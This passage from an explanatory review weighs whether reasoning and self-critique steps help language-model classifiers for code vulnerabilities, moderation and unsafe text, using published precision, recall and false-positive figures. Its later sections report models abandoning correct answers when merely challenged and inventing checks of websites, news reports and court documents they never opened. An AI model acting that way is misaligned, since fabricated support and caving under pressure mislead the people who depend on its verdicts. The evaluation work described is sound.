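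The gap is recall minus the false positive rate. It would be about zero for a classifier that raised alarms at random, so it roughly measures how well a model separates flawed code from repaired code. With reasoning, DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost the most recall, falling 27.1 points from 73.45% to 46.31%, but its false positive rate fell slightly more, by 27.7 points. It raised fewer alarms but was hardly any better at telling flawed code from repaired code. The gap shrank in the other four models, and DeepSeek-Coder raised more false alarms than it did without reasoning.

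When the training data was misleading, reasoning made the models only slightly better at distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code. Models trained on vulnerable functions and unrelated harmless ones flagged nearly all repaired code when they answered directly, but 40% to 65% of it when they reasoned first. Their recall on the same test also fell, from about 97% to between 46% and 69%, so the gap between recall and the false positive rate grew only from 2 or 3 points to between 3 and 6.

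On test sets where the harmless functions were unrelated to the vulnerable ones, reasoning lowered these models' recall by 18 to 34 points and raised the false positive rate of three of the five. Some of this decline in performance may come from losing a shortcut, since the models that answered directly probably did well by recognising the kind of code that tends to contain flaws.

Huang, Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a model conservative, because a model that can't build a complete argument for a flaw calls the code harmless. But in another of their experiments, reasoning made some models less cautious. About 56% of the functions in the original training data were vulnerable, and for this experiment they retrained the models on complete pairs, with one repaired function for every vulnerable one. On the pairs whose two versions were most alike, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's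 false positive rate from 32% to 46% and its recall from 40% to 50%. Both DeepSeek models also flagged more functions in those pairs when they reasoned. The models that answered directly may have learned the mix of labels in their training data, in which case whether reasoning leads to more or fewer flags depends on how often the direct model flagged code.

### Small average gains at a high price

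Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models are a narrow sample, and most builders prompt a larger model instead. Guo and colleagues tested nine models by prompting them (their abstract counts ten). The five tasks were classifying news by topic, questions by the type of answer needed, and sentences by sentiment, and detecting irony and sarcasm in posts. They compared seven strategies, including answering directly, and ran each five times.

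Simple chain of thought adds only an instruction to reason step by step. Long chain of thought allows up to 2,048 tokens. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several separate chains. Tree of thoughts branches into several possible next steps, scores them and follows the most promising. Graph of thoughts can also merge branches. The seventh strategy, bagging of cues, combines tentative answers from separate fragments of reasoning.

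They report that simple chain of thought and self-consistency typically gain 1 to 3 points on large models. Their detailed results show a smaller gain for simple chain of thought. Across five large models and five tasks, it raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) in 15 of the 25 combinations and lowered it in 10. The average gain was about half a point, all of it from DeepSeek-V3.2. The other four models lost 0.3 points on average.

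The elaborate strategies lowered scores more. With tree of thoughts, GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics fell from 82.8 to 48.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 81.5 to 65.4. The choice of strategy barely affected GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, whose average accuracy stayed between 88.3% and 90.4%. Newer models may be just as steady, in which case there would be less reason to avoid reasoning but also less reason to pay for it.

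Guo and colleagues report that some reasoning methods, including self-consistency and tree of thoughts, multiplied token use by 10 to 100. Based on their efficiency figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 on news topics, simple chain of thought used about 5 times as many tokens as a direct answer, long chain of thought about 12 times, self-consistency about 25 times and tree of thoughts about 80 times.

None of this shows what happened to false positives, because the study reports only accuracy and F1.

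### When more thinking makes verdicts worse

*Overthinking* is the usual name for extra reasoning that makes a model's answer worse. Guo and colleagues conclude that moderate reasoning helps and excessive reasoning hurts, but their comparison only partly supports this because their strategies differ in structure as well as length. The long chain-of-thought strategy gave DeepSeek-V3.2 its best scores on three of the five tasks but lowered Qwen3-Max's irony score from 79.0 to 75.5.

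A cleaner test is to run the same model with its thinking mode on and off. Dong, She and colleagues (2026) did this with two models in *GMP*, a benchmark for content moderation. In the first task, a model lists every violation in a post, choosing from twelve categories such as insult or graphic violence. In the second, it decides whether a post breaks a particular platform's rules. The rules for an esports chat, for example, forbid insults about gender but allow other insults.

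| | DeepSeek-v3.1, off → on | GLM-4.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| First task: micro-F1 (all label decisions pooled) | 0.83 → 0.68 | 0.83 → 0.78 |
| First task: macro-F1 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.52 |
| First task: average share of a post's violations found | 0.86 → 0.63 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| First task: "safety accuracy" | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.96 → 0.92 |
| Second task: average F1 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
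| Seconds per post | 9.7 → 70.0 | 4.6 → 11.2 |

Dong and colleagues define safety accuracy as the share of harmless posts that a model leaves alone. By that definition, both models missed more violations with thinking, and their false positive rates doubled. If thinking had only made the models more cautious about flagging posts, those rates would have fallen. However, the safety scores in a related table correspond to whole numbers of posts out of all 1,400, not out of the 420 harmless ones. Safety accuracy may therefore be the share of all posts that a model correctly sorted into harmless and violating, which wouldn't show whether false positives had increased.

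The labels are another weakness, because three models labelled the posts and people stepped in only when all three disagreed. DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of the three, so its score without thinking may be inflated if it also labelled without thinking. GLM-4.5 did not label any posts, and its score dropped less with thinking turned on.

Dong and colleagues hypothesize that open-ended reasoning leads a model away from the literal wording of the rules. A longer chain of reasoning also gives a model more room to invent supporting details, which the section on unsupported justifications covers.

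### Recall under a strict limit on false positives

A classifier can become more accurate but less useful to someone who can tolerate very few false alarms. Accuracy describes performance at one threshold, usually 0.5, but a message filter or a package scanner may have to run at a false positive rate of 1% or less. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured recall at similarly low false positive rates.

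They used two tasks: detecting unsafe requests and replies, and detecting answers that the accompanying reference text doesn't support. They let the model finish its reasoning, or skipped the reasoning in the direct condition, and then read off the probabilities it gave to the two possible labels. Next they raised the threshold until at most 1% of the harmless items set off an alarm, and counted how many harmful items the classifier still caught. For a Llama-3-8B model that they had fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, the results were:

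| | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 19.8% | 3.7% |

If 1% of items were harmful and the false positive rate was 1%, this loss of recall would cut precision from about 29% to 12%.

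This model is the most extreme case, but reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19 of the study's comparisons of average results, which cover different models and the two tasks. Recall fell by 1 to 26 points, even though accuracy rose in 16 of the comparisons. At higher false positive rates, the difference often shrank or reversed. For Lynx-8B, a model built to detect unsupported answers, reasoning lowered recall from 46.5% to 35.4% at a 1% false positive rate but raised it from 71.6% to 77.9% at 15%.

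The loss occurs even when reasoning removes false alarms at the default threshold. When Llama-3-8B answered directly without fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving fewer than half as many false alarms. The problem is the model's confidence in those that remain.

Suppose a test has 1,000 harmless items and a 1% limit on false positives, which allows ten. A direct classifier wrongly flags 200 harmless items at the default threshold, but only ten of them score above 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.9 meets the limit and still catches every harmful item that scores higher. A reasoning classifier wrongly flags only 100 harmless items at the default threshold, but 50 of them score above 0.99. Meeting the limit requires a threshold above 0.99, where tiny differences in score determine which items are flagged, and the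 classifier then misses many harmful items.

Chegini and colleagues found this pattern in their models' scores. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong verdicts. They also cut reasoning off after each token to see how the score changed. For one safe message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average across false positives rose in the same way, although some of that rise was inevitable because they averaged only items that ended as false positives.

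Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote a confidence score from 0 to 100, recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 10.0% for direct answers and 15.5% with reasoning. Label probabilities from the same prompts gave 30.6% and 16.8%, respectively. On several datasets, recall with the written scores was zero, probably because models mostly write a few round numbers, which leaves too few possible thresholds.

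Two remedies helped somewhat. The first was to instruct the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one set of chat messages, though direct answers still did better overall. The second was to average the direct and reasoned scores, which requires running the model both ways. On the unsupported-answer task, the averaged score generally matched or beat the better of the two. On the safety task, it beat the direct score for three of the five models with published averages, once by only a tenth of a point, and did worse for the other two.

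Reasoning can also improve recall under a strict limit on false positives. On a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model's false positive rate on this set was already 2.4% at the default threshold, so reaching 1% took only a small change in the threshold.

The study doesn't cover code or phishing, and it tested open models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in a current classifier is uncertain. A builder can repeat the measurement on any model that exposes its label probabilities. The builder should compare results with and without reasoning at the same false positive rate, because using each mode's default threshold would mix differences in score quality with differences in threshold. With only 300 harmless items, a 1% false positive limit would depend on the three highest-scoring ones.

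### Tasks that reward reasoning

Reasoning helps most when the verdict depends on several linked steps and the prompt contains all the facts. In the tests of unsupported answers, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5% on questions about company finances, and from 54.7% to 80.4% on a reading test that requires operations such as counting and arithmetic. On questions about biomedical research, it lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 89.6% to 83.7%, and the other two reasoning models also lost accuracy. Even the large gains didn't make the classifier fit for a strict false positive limit, because recall at a 1% false positive rate stayed below 16% on the finance and reading tests, with or without reasoning.

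The lookup-table program is a good case for reasoning because the model has to keep track of two keys and every line it needs is in one file. If the table were in a helper class the model couldn't see, it could only guess, however long it reasoned.

Huang, Sun and colleagues used another language model to sort the errors in their models' reasoning. They found that false alarms came disproportionately from misreading the order in which code runs and from wrong beliefs about library functions. For Qwen2.5-Coder in one setting, these made up 32.0% and 17.7% of the errors behind false alarms, but 6.1% and 5.2% of those behind missed flaws. Better reasoning could fix the first kind of error, while fixing the second may require documentation that the model doesn't have.

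Models usually have less to reason about when a rule is literal. If a post plainly belongs to a category the rule forbids, there are no intermediate steps to get right, and the first moderation task shows that thinking can make results worse. But on the second task, thinking raised DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 score by five points. Some of that task's rules permit content that models normally flag, such as insults in an esports chat, and reasoning may help a model apply the given rule instead of its usual standard. GLM-4.5 lost two points on the same task, so these results only justify testing whether reasoning helps.

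It is harder to predict whether reasoning will help a model judge tone. For plain sentiment, it seems to add little. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested four small models on laptop and restaurant reviews that mixed praise and complaint. When asked to reason, the models described the sentiment towards each feature before judging the whole review.

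With one worked example in the prompt, reasoning raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters, from 24% to 62% on one set of reviews. The larger models gained little. The gain for the largest, with 27 billion parameters, shrank from 18 points with one example to nothing with eighteen, so reasoning may mostly have clarified the task. However, the reviews had no official overall labels, so Zheng and colleagues created them from a weighted vote of the models' own answers. The accuracy figures therefore partly measure agreement among the models.

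Guo and colleagues found their largest gains on irony and sarcasm. Long reasoning raised the large model Kimi-K2's score from 56.4 to 68.9 on sarcasm, and tree of thoughts, which was so harmful on news topics, raised the small Qwen3-8B's from 32.0 to 67.7. Detecting sarcasm may take a reasoning step that plain sentiment doesn't need, because the model has to compare what a post literally says with what it means.

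Part of the gain may still come from a shift in operating point. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, it was right on only 32% of the sarcasm posts. Random guessing between the two labels would be right half the time, so the model must have been heavily overusing one of them. Any strategy that made it use that label less would have raised its score, even if it got no better at detecting sarcasm. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 77.5% of the posts when it answered directly, but only 56.2% with simple chain of thought.

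## Adding a self-critique step

The effect of a self-critique step is easier to measure than that of reasoning because the step comes after the verdict. The builder can compare the verdicts from before and after the step, and count how many it changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

### The loop and its origins

The full loop has three calls. The first produces a verdict with reasons, the second a critique, and the third a revised verdict, which may match the original. Many builders merge the last two calls, and some run the loop several times. The model is called the *critic* when it reviews a verdict.

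Two papers from 2023 made the loop popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, stopping early if the comments contained a stop signal. Each rewrite drew on all the earlier drafts and comments. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but most of those tasks, such as writing more engaging replies in a conversation, had no single right answer. On school mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, none of the three main models gained more than 0.2 points.

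The critic was the weak part. ChatGPT solved only about 75% of the mathematics problems, but its feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of them. Even if all its objections had been to wrong answers, it would have flagged fewer than a quarter of its wrong answers.

*Reflexion* (2023) added a memory to self-critique. An agent attempts a task, receives a signal such as pass or fail, writes a note about what went wrong, and reads the note before its next attempt. The paper reports gains of up to 22 points on decision-making tasks, 20 on questions that require several facts, and 11 on programming. In programming, the signal can come from running the code. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that for the questions, it came from checking against the correct answers. A security classifier rarely gets either kind of signal, and its notes may record false lessons, which the next section discusses.

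### What withdrawing alarms does to precision

Suppose the critic reviews only alarms. It withdraws a true alarm with probability a and a false alarm with probability b. If the first pass raised T true alarms and F false ones, T(1 − a) and F(1 − b) remain on average. Recall is therefore 1 − a times what it was, and the false positive rate is 1 − b times what it was. The odds that an alarm is right, meaning the number of true alarms per false one, become

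(T / F) × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

A self-critique step raises precision only if it withdraws a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. A critic that withdrew alarms at random would withdraw the same share of both, so it would lose real problems and leave precision unchanged.

In the 10,000-item example, the first pass raised 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, 81 true and 198 false alarms remain. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, and precision rises from 15% to 29%. The critique step removes 297 false alarms, which would have taken 50 to 100 hours to review at Tencent's pace, but it also causes nine more problems to be missed. High precision requires a far better critic. If a stays at 0.1, b must be about 0.84 for 50% precision and about 0.98 for 90%.

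Accuracy can be misleading here. False alarms outnumber true ones by more than five to one, so a critic with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 would withdraw 54 true alarms and 99 false ones. Accuracy would rise slightly, but precision would fall to about 8% and recall to 36%.

Even when b is greater than a, the critique may not be worth the extra calls. In the example, it moves the classifier from 90% recall at a 5% false positive rate to 81% recall at 2%. Raising the alarm threshold on the first pass also tends to remove more false alarms than true ones, and it needs no extra calls. If the first pass alone catches more than 81% of harmful items when its threshold is set for a 2% false positive rate, raising the threshold is better than adding the critique.

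### Reviewing the items that raised no alarm

A critic that also reviews "no alarm" verdicts can recover missed problems. Suppose it recovers 30% of the ten misses and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,405 harmless items that the first pass cleared. That adds three true alarms and about 188 false ones. Combining these with the alarms that survived the first review gives 84 true and 386 false alarms, which brings precision back down to about 18%.

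Even a 2% error rate produces many false positives among 9,405 harmless items. To recover those three problems without lowering precision below 29%, the critic could wrongly flag only about seven of these items, or less than 0.1%. It would also have to review 10,000 verdicts instead of 585.

The damage would barely show on a benchmark where 52% of the items were harmful, as in the OWASP Benchmark. Reviewing the cleared items with the same critic would lower precision only from 98% to 96% and raise recall from 81% to 84%, which would look like a reasonable trade. In Liu and Gao's small trial, a model wrongly flagged repaired functions that it had first cleared, which suggests that the risk is real for code.

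### The effect of merely being challenged

The values of a and b depend on the model, the task and the prompt. The experiment closest to the classifier case is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), which didn't ask for a critique. It gave ten models seven classification tasks, then challenged each answer, right or wrong, with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". The models could confirm or change their answers. Over 67,640 of these short conversations, models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17 points on average.

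The separate rates for right and wrong answers show a more mixed result than the fall in accuracy suggests. The last two columns of this table use those rates as a and b in the 10,000-item example, where recall was 90% and precision 15% before review.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Accuracy, in points | Recall in the example | Precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
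| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 | 81% | 19% |
| PaLM-bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 | 81% | 16% |
| Claude V2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 | 41% | 29% |

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so even an empty challenge partly separated the two. Accuracy fell because most of the first answers were right, so there were far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Most of the alarms in the example are wrong, so the same behaviour would raise precision. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates, precision would match the 29% of the worked example, but the classifier would miss more than half of the harmful items.

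These averages combine changes in both directions, but a critic that reviews only alarms can change an answer only by withdrawing an alarm. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, eight of the ten models mostly changed "consistent" to "inconsistent". If "inconsistent" counts as the alarm, those models were mainly raising alarms. About 95% of GPT-4's changes were from "inconsistent" to "consistent". A builder therefore has to measure a and b on alarms alone.

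When asked "Are you absolutely certain about that?", models changed 21% of their right answers and 31% of their wrong ones. When the prompt was "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54% and 69%. The wording of a critique prompt works much like an alarm threshold, since a more sceptical prompt removes more true alarms as well as more false ones.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

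A critique step normally involves more than a yes-or-no judgment, but early results with full critiques were also poor. Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer, review their answers and answer again. After one round, GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense multiple-choice questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second round. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so that the models revised only wrong answers, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the commonsense questions. This sets *a* to zero, which no real critic can do.

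Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning on tasks such as sorting words, and asked five models to identify the first wrong step. GPT-4 did best but was right only 53% of the time. Human annotators without special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly. Models objected to error-free reasoning more often when asked about every step separately, probably because each extra question was another chance to find fault.

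A model that was told where its mistake was could often recover by rewriting that step and continuing from there. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, this repaired 44% of wrong answers and spoiled 7% of right ones (three of 45). Rewriting a randomly chosen step repaired 20% of wrong answers, so part of the gain came from trying again. Tyen and colleagues calculated that the same correction step would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

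That calculation explains many of the contradictory results about self-correction. The direction of the change depends on how often the model was right to begin with, as well as on the quality of the critic. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine with newer models on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Their percentages correspond to these counts out of 98 puzzles:

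| Model | Right, before → after | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 → 25 | 24 of 38 (63%) | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| GPT-4o | 17 → 33 | 11 of 17 (65%) | 27 of 81 (33%) |
| o3-mini | 85 → 85 | 11 of 85 (13%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83 → 51 | 37 of 83 (45%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |

GPT-4o was the only model whose score improved, even though it changed right answers to wrong ones at about twice the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. A model can still be useful for reviewing alarms when self-critique leaves its accuracy unchanged. Self-Refine did not improve o3-mini's score, but o3-mini had by far the best combination of the two rates. A critic that withdrew false and true alarms at those rates would raise precision in the 10,000-item example to about 51%, with recall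 at 78%. However, the 85% correction rate is based on only thirteen wrong answers, and solving a puzzle is a different task from judging an alarm.

Self-Refine lowered average accuracy across five tasks for three of the four models and raised GPT-4o's by two points. Reflexion lowered it for the same three models and left GPT-4o's unchanged. Wan and colleagues ran both methods as baselines for their own, so they may have put less effort into tuning them.

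### Whether revising differs from answering again

A second verdict can improve on the first simply because the model has had another try. To separate this effect from that of self-critique, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revised answers with fresh ones that the same model wrote without seeing its first answer. They tested five models on three tasks, with ten runs of each. Of the 15 comparisons, eight showed no statistically significant difference, six favoured the fresh answer and one favoured the revision. The revision did better with Claude 3.5 on questions about the order of events, where accuracy was 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with a fresh answer. Tao and colleagues overlook this result in their text, where they write that no revision produced a significant gain.

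Revision reduced accuracy most when models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, and all five models ended up further from the true rating. Part of the harm came from prompting the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. With a prompt to revise only if they could identify a specific error, they changed far fewer ratings and lost less accuracy.

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation, which is that a model derives its first answer from the item, so seeing that answer again adds no information about what is correct. This is true of an ideal reasoner, which would use everything in the item the first time. A real model may miss a line of code on the first reading and catch it on the second, so the argument is a reason to expect little gain from revision but doesn't rule one out.

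Their own measurements show that models can detect some of their errors. On a set of four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Accuracy didn't rise, partly because the replacement was often wrong too. Even when told that an answer was wrong, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 chose the right one only 17% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the other three options. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right one 41% of the time.

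Results like these understate how much a critic could help an alarm, because an alarm has only two labels, so a critic that notices a wrong verdict can correct it by switching to the other label. The worked example assumes that the critic withdraws false alarms six times as often as true ones, which is within the range for the four-choice questions. On the film ratings, however, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Checking whether data can reach a command may be more like answering the four-choice questions, while judging whether a post is insulting may be closer to rating films.

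Revision also lowered newer models' accuracy on the four-choice questions, from 96.8% to 96.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.2% to 83.1% for GPT-5.2. Both are well behind the current models, which may do better.

If a revision is largely another attempt, it should often repeat the same mistakes. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test without copying existing items. Three language-model judges accepted 23% of the first attempts. For each rejected question, the model explained what had gone wrong, advised itself and tried again, and the share of acceptable questions rose to 44%. That share could not have fallen, because accepted questions were not retried. Among the new attempts that failed, 85% failed for the same type of reason as before, but some faults were so common that chance alone would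 have produced about 75%. A plain retry without advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of self-advice, which is stronger evidence that a revision is largely another attempt.

Reasoning models also check their own work before they answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, found that about 85% to 95% of the rechecks in one model's mathematical reasoning merely confirmed the earlier step. This shows that rechecks are often unnecessary, but not that they fail to catch errors, because even a perfect checker will nearly always confirm the steps if nearly all of them are right. The share of wrong steps that the rechecks catch would be a more useful figure. Long and colleagues also cut token use by up to 20%, with little or no loss of accuracy, by interrupting rechecks of kinds that had rarely found errors in the past.

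Critiques can also help on one task and hurt on another. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. When they gave the model the same four answers without critiques, it scored 60.7 on TruthfulQA and 80.8% on HotpotQA, so the critiques account for both the gain and the loss.

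In another experiment on HotpotQA, Li and colleagues added wrong answers to the candidates. Critiques helped only when the share of correct candidates was below about 20% for easy questions and about 50% for hard ones. Critiques also made the model less likely to side with the majority of its candidates, which helps when the majority is wrong but hurts when it is right.

### Trained critics and claims that are easy to check

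Defenders of self-correction accept many of these results but argue that they come from the least promising setup, in which a model reviews its own work with no special training and no new information. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that this setup works on tasks in general. They found better results when models had reliable outside feedback or extensive training in self-correction, or when answers were unusually easy to check.

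Outside feedback includes the output of a program or a proof checker. If the classifier flags a piece of code, for example, a test could try to carry out the attack. A successful attack is strong evidence that the alarm is right, though a failed one doesn't prove the code is safe. Other files in the project can also provide new information, and the section on evidence about the case itself covers them.

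Training has had mixed success. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes and tested it on tasks it hadn't seen in training. On four of the five tasks, it beat a much larger model that had only instructions and examples, but at best it was right 38% of the time. Their simulations suggested that a critic would need to be right about 60% to 70% of the time to do more good than harm on most tasks. Laban and colleagues trained a small model on invented conversations in which half of the challenged answers were right. Afterward, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points when it was challenged, compared with 9.5 before. A builder with a record of old alarms and developers' decisions about them could create similar training data, with a realistic mix of true and false alarms.

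A task is easy to check if its answer divides into parts that a critic can verify one at a time. Triage verdicts often divide this way. For example, the reason given for the earlier verdict on the lookup-table program split into four claims. A verdict like "This email feels suspicious" doesn't split into claims like these.

Wan and colleagues had the model describe the task before revising its answer, listing the variables, the constraints and the kind of problem. This raised average accuracy over the five tasks from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The gain may come more from the description than from the revision. A fair baseline would put the same description before the first answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues made a similar change when they improved a first prompt by moving the critique's instructions into it.

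None of the experiments in the last four sub-sections measured a and b on security alarms. They show which outcomes are plausible, but a builder still needs figures for a and b from the classifier's own alarms.

### Choosing what to review, what to show and when to stop

When harmful items are rare, reviewing only the alarms is a sensible default because it can't create new false alarms and needs few calls. If a miss would do serious harm, the critic can also review a small group of cleared items, such as those that scored just below the threshold. Li and colleagues suggest using a critique when repeated answers to the same question disagree, since answers that agree are more likely to be right. But a classifier can be consistently wrong about a hard negative, and this rule would leave that false alarm in place.

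The critic needs the item and the exact claim behind the alarm. It may not need the whole first explanation, which can lead it to repeat the original mistake. A builder can test this by running the critic with and without the explanation. The prompt should let the critic either keep or withdraw the alarm, and require a specific reason for any change, such as the line that stops the dangerous value from reaching the command. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, specific comments also led to better rewrites than general ones. For reversing the sentiment of a text, the score was 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with general ones. A specific reason can still be false, as the next section shows with SocketAI, a malware detector with a reviewing step. The section on comparing several verdicts discusses whether a separate model makes a better critic.

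One round is usually enough. If a second round worked as well as the first, the 81 true and 198 false alarms would become about 73 and 79, and precision would reach 48%. But the critic has already accepted the remaining false alarms once, so b will probably be lower the second time. Tao and colleagues let models revise up to five times and found almost no gain after the first revision. Further rounds can also withdraw more true alarms. A loop that continues until the critic approves the verdict is especially risky, because the critic can reject a correct verdict in any round, but the loop stops as soon as it approves a wrong one.

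Measuring a takes more data than measuring b, because true alarms are scarce. If the critic withdrew nine of 90 true alarms in a test, the 95% Wilson interval for a would be about 5% to 18%, which corresponds to a recall between 74% and 85%. Once the classifier is in use, people need to check a random sample of the withdrawn alarms, because any true ones would otherwise go unnoticed. In the worked example, nine of the 306 withdrawn alarms are true, so a sample of 100 would contain about three true ones.

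## How unsupported justifications grow

An unsupported claim can start as a guess, and it does little harm while the model still treats it as one. It causes problems when later text treats it as fact and builds on it, whether in the next paragraph of the same chain of thought, a critique of the verdict, or a note that an agent reads before its next attempt. The resulting justification may still be faithful to how the model reached its verdict, because the invented detail may have produced that verdict.

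### From a guess to a confident answer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without access to search or documents, and varied how long the models thought. The researchers used a built-in setting where a model had one, and otherwise added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and to say "I don't know" otherwise, and they measured right and wrong answers as shares of all the questions.

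Extra thinking rarely improved accuracy. At its highest setting, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their share rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Ninety-five percent of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer with less thinking.

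So longer thinking mainly made these models more willing to answer. A classifier with only two labels would hide this change, because it has to choose "alarm" or "no alarm" even when it is uncertain. A third label, "not enough information", makes the change visible.

One question was when a Toronto computer scientist became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. With little thinking, gpt-oss-20b went through several years and declined to answer. With more, it wrote "maybe in 2005", then that the scientist's CV might list that year, and then that it recalled the name from the 2005 list on the society's website. It answered 2005, but the correct year was 1993. Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar with a question about the bond in a criminal case. With a limit of 256 thinking tokens, it used them all and declined to answer. With 512, it wrote that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries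 of court documents all put the bond at $2 million. The correct amount was $3,000. Neither model could open a website or a document, but a reviewer could easily mistake these passages for real checks.

Zhao and colleagues see signs of confirmation bias here. They also report that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its reasoning at low effort, but only 17% through at high effort. The high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably still came later in absolute terms. The model then spent a longer stretch of text returning to the answer and adding support.

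Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave fewer wrong answers when they thought for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 percentage points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. But in about 93% and 89% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, respectively, the model had declined to answer instead of finding the right answer. Declining is still useful if a person then takes over the item.

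Reasoning models recheck their work as they go, which ought to catch some early mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, using thoughts that rambled, addressed an unrelated or slightly altered question, or contained errors. They first asked open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters whether each thought was helpful. Then they put the same thoughts at the start of the models' reasoning and let the models continue.

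When asked, the large models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, though all the models struggled to spot flawed solutions. Recovering from a planted thought was much harder, and in the worst case it cost a model 92% of its original accuracy. The researchers read 30 failures in which the largest model had started from a short irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model continued that line of thought. It rechecked its work in 29 of the 30, but only checked steps within the wrong problem.

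An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the thought was a flawed solution or a complete solution to an altered question. Even then, accuracy reached about half its normal level at best. Current models may recover better, particularly from thoughts they wrote themselves. Still, if a classifier's reasoning starts from a mistaken suspicion, rerunning the classifier from scratch looks more promising than telling it to look again.

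### The same error through several reviews

A separate critique starts with a new prompt, but that prompt usually contains the old error. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes SocketAI, which looks for malware in npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the study describes unusually clearly what the models wrote when they raised false alarms.

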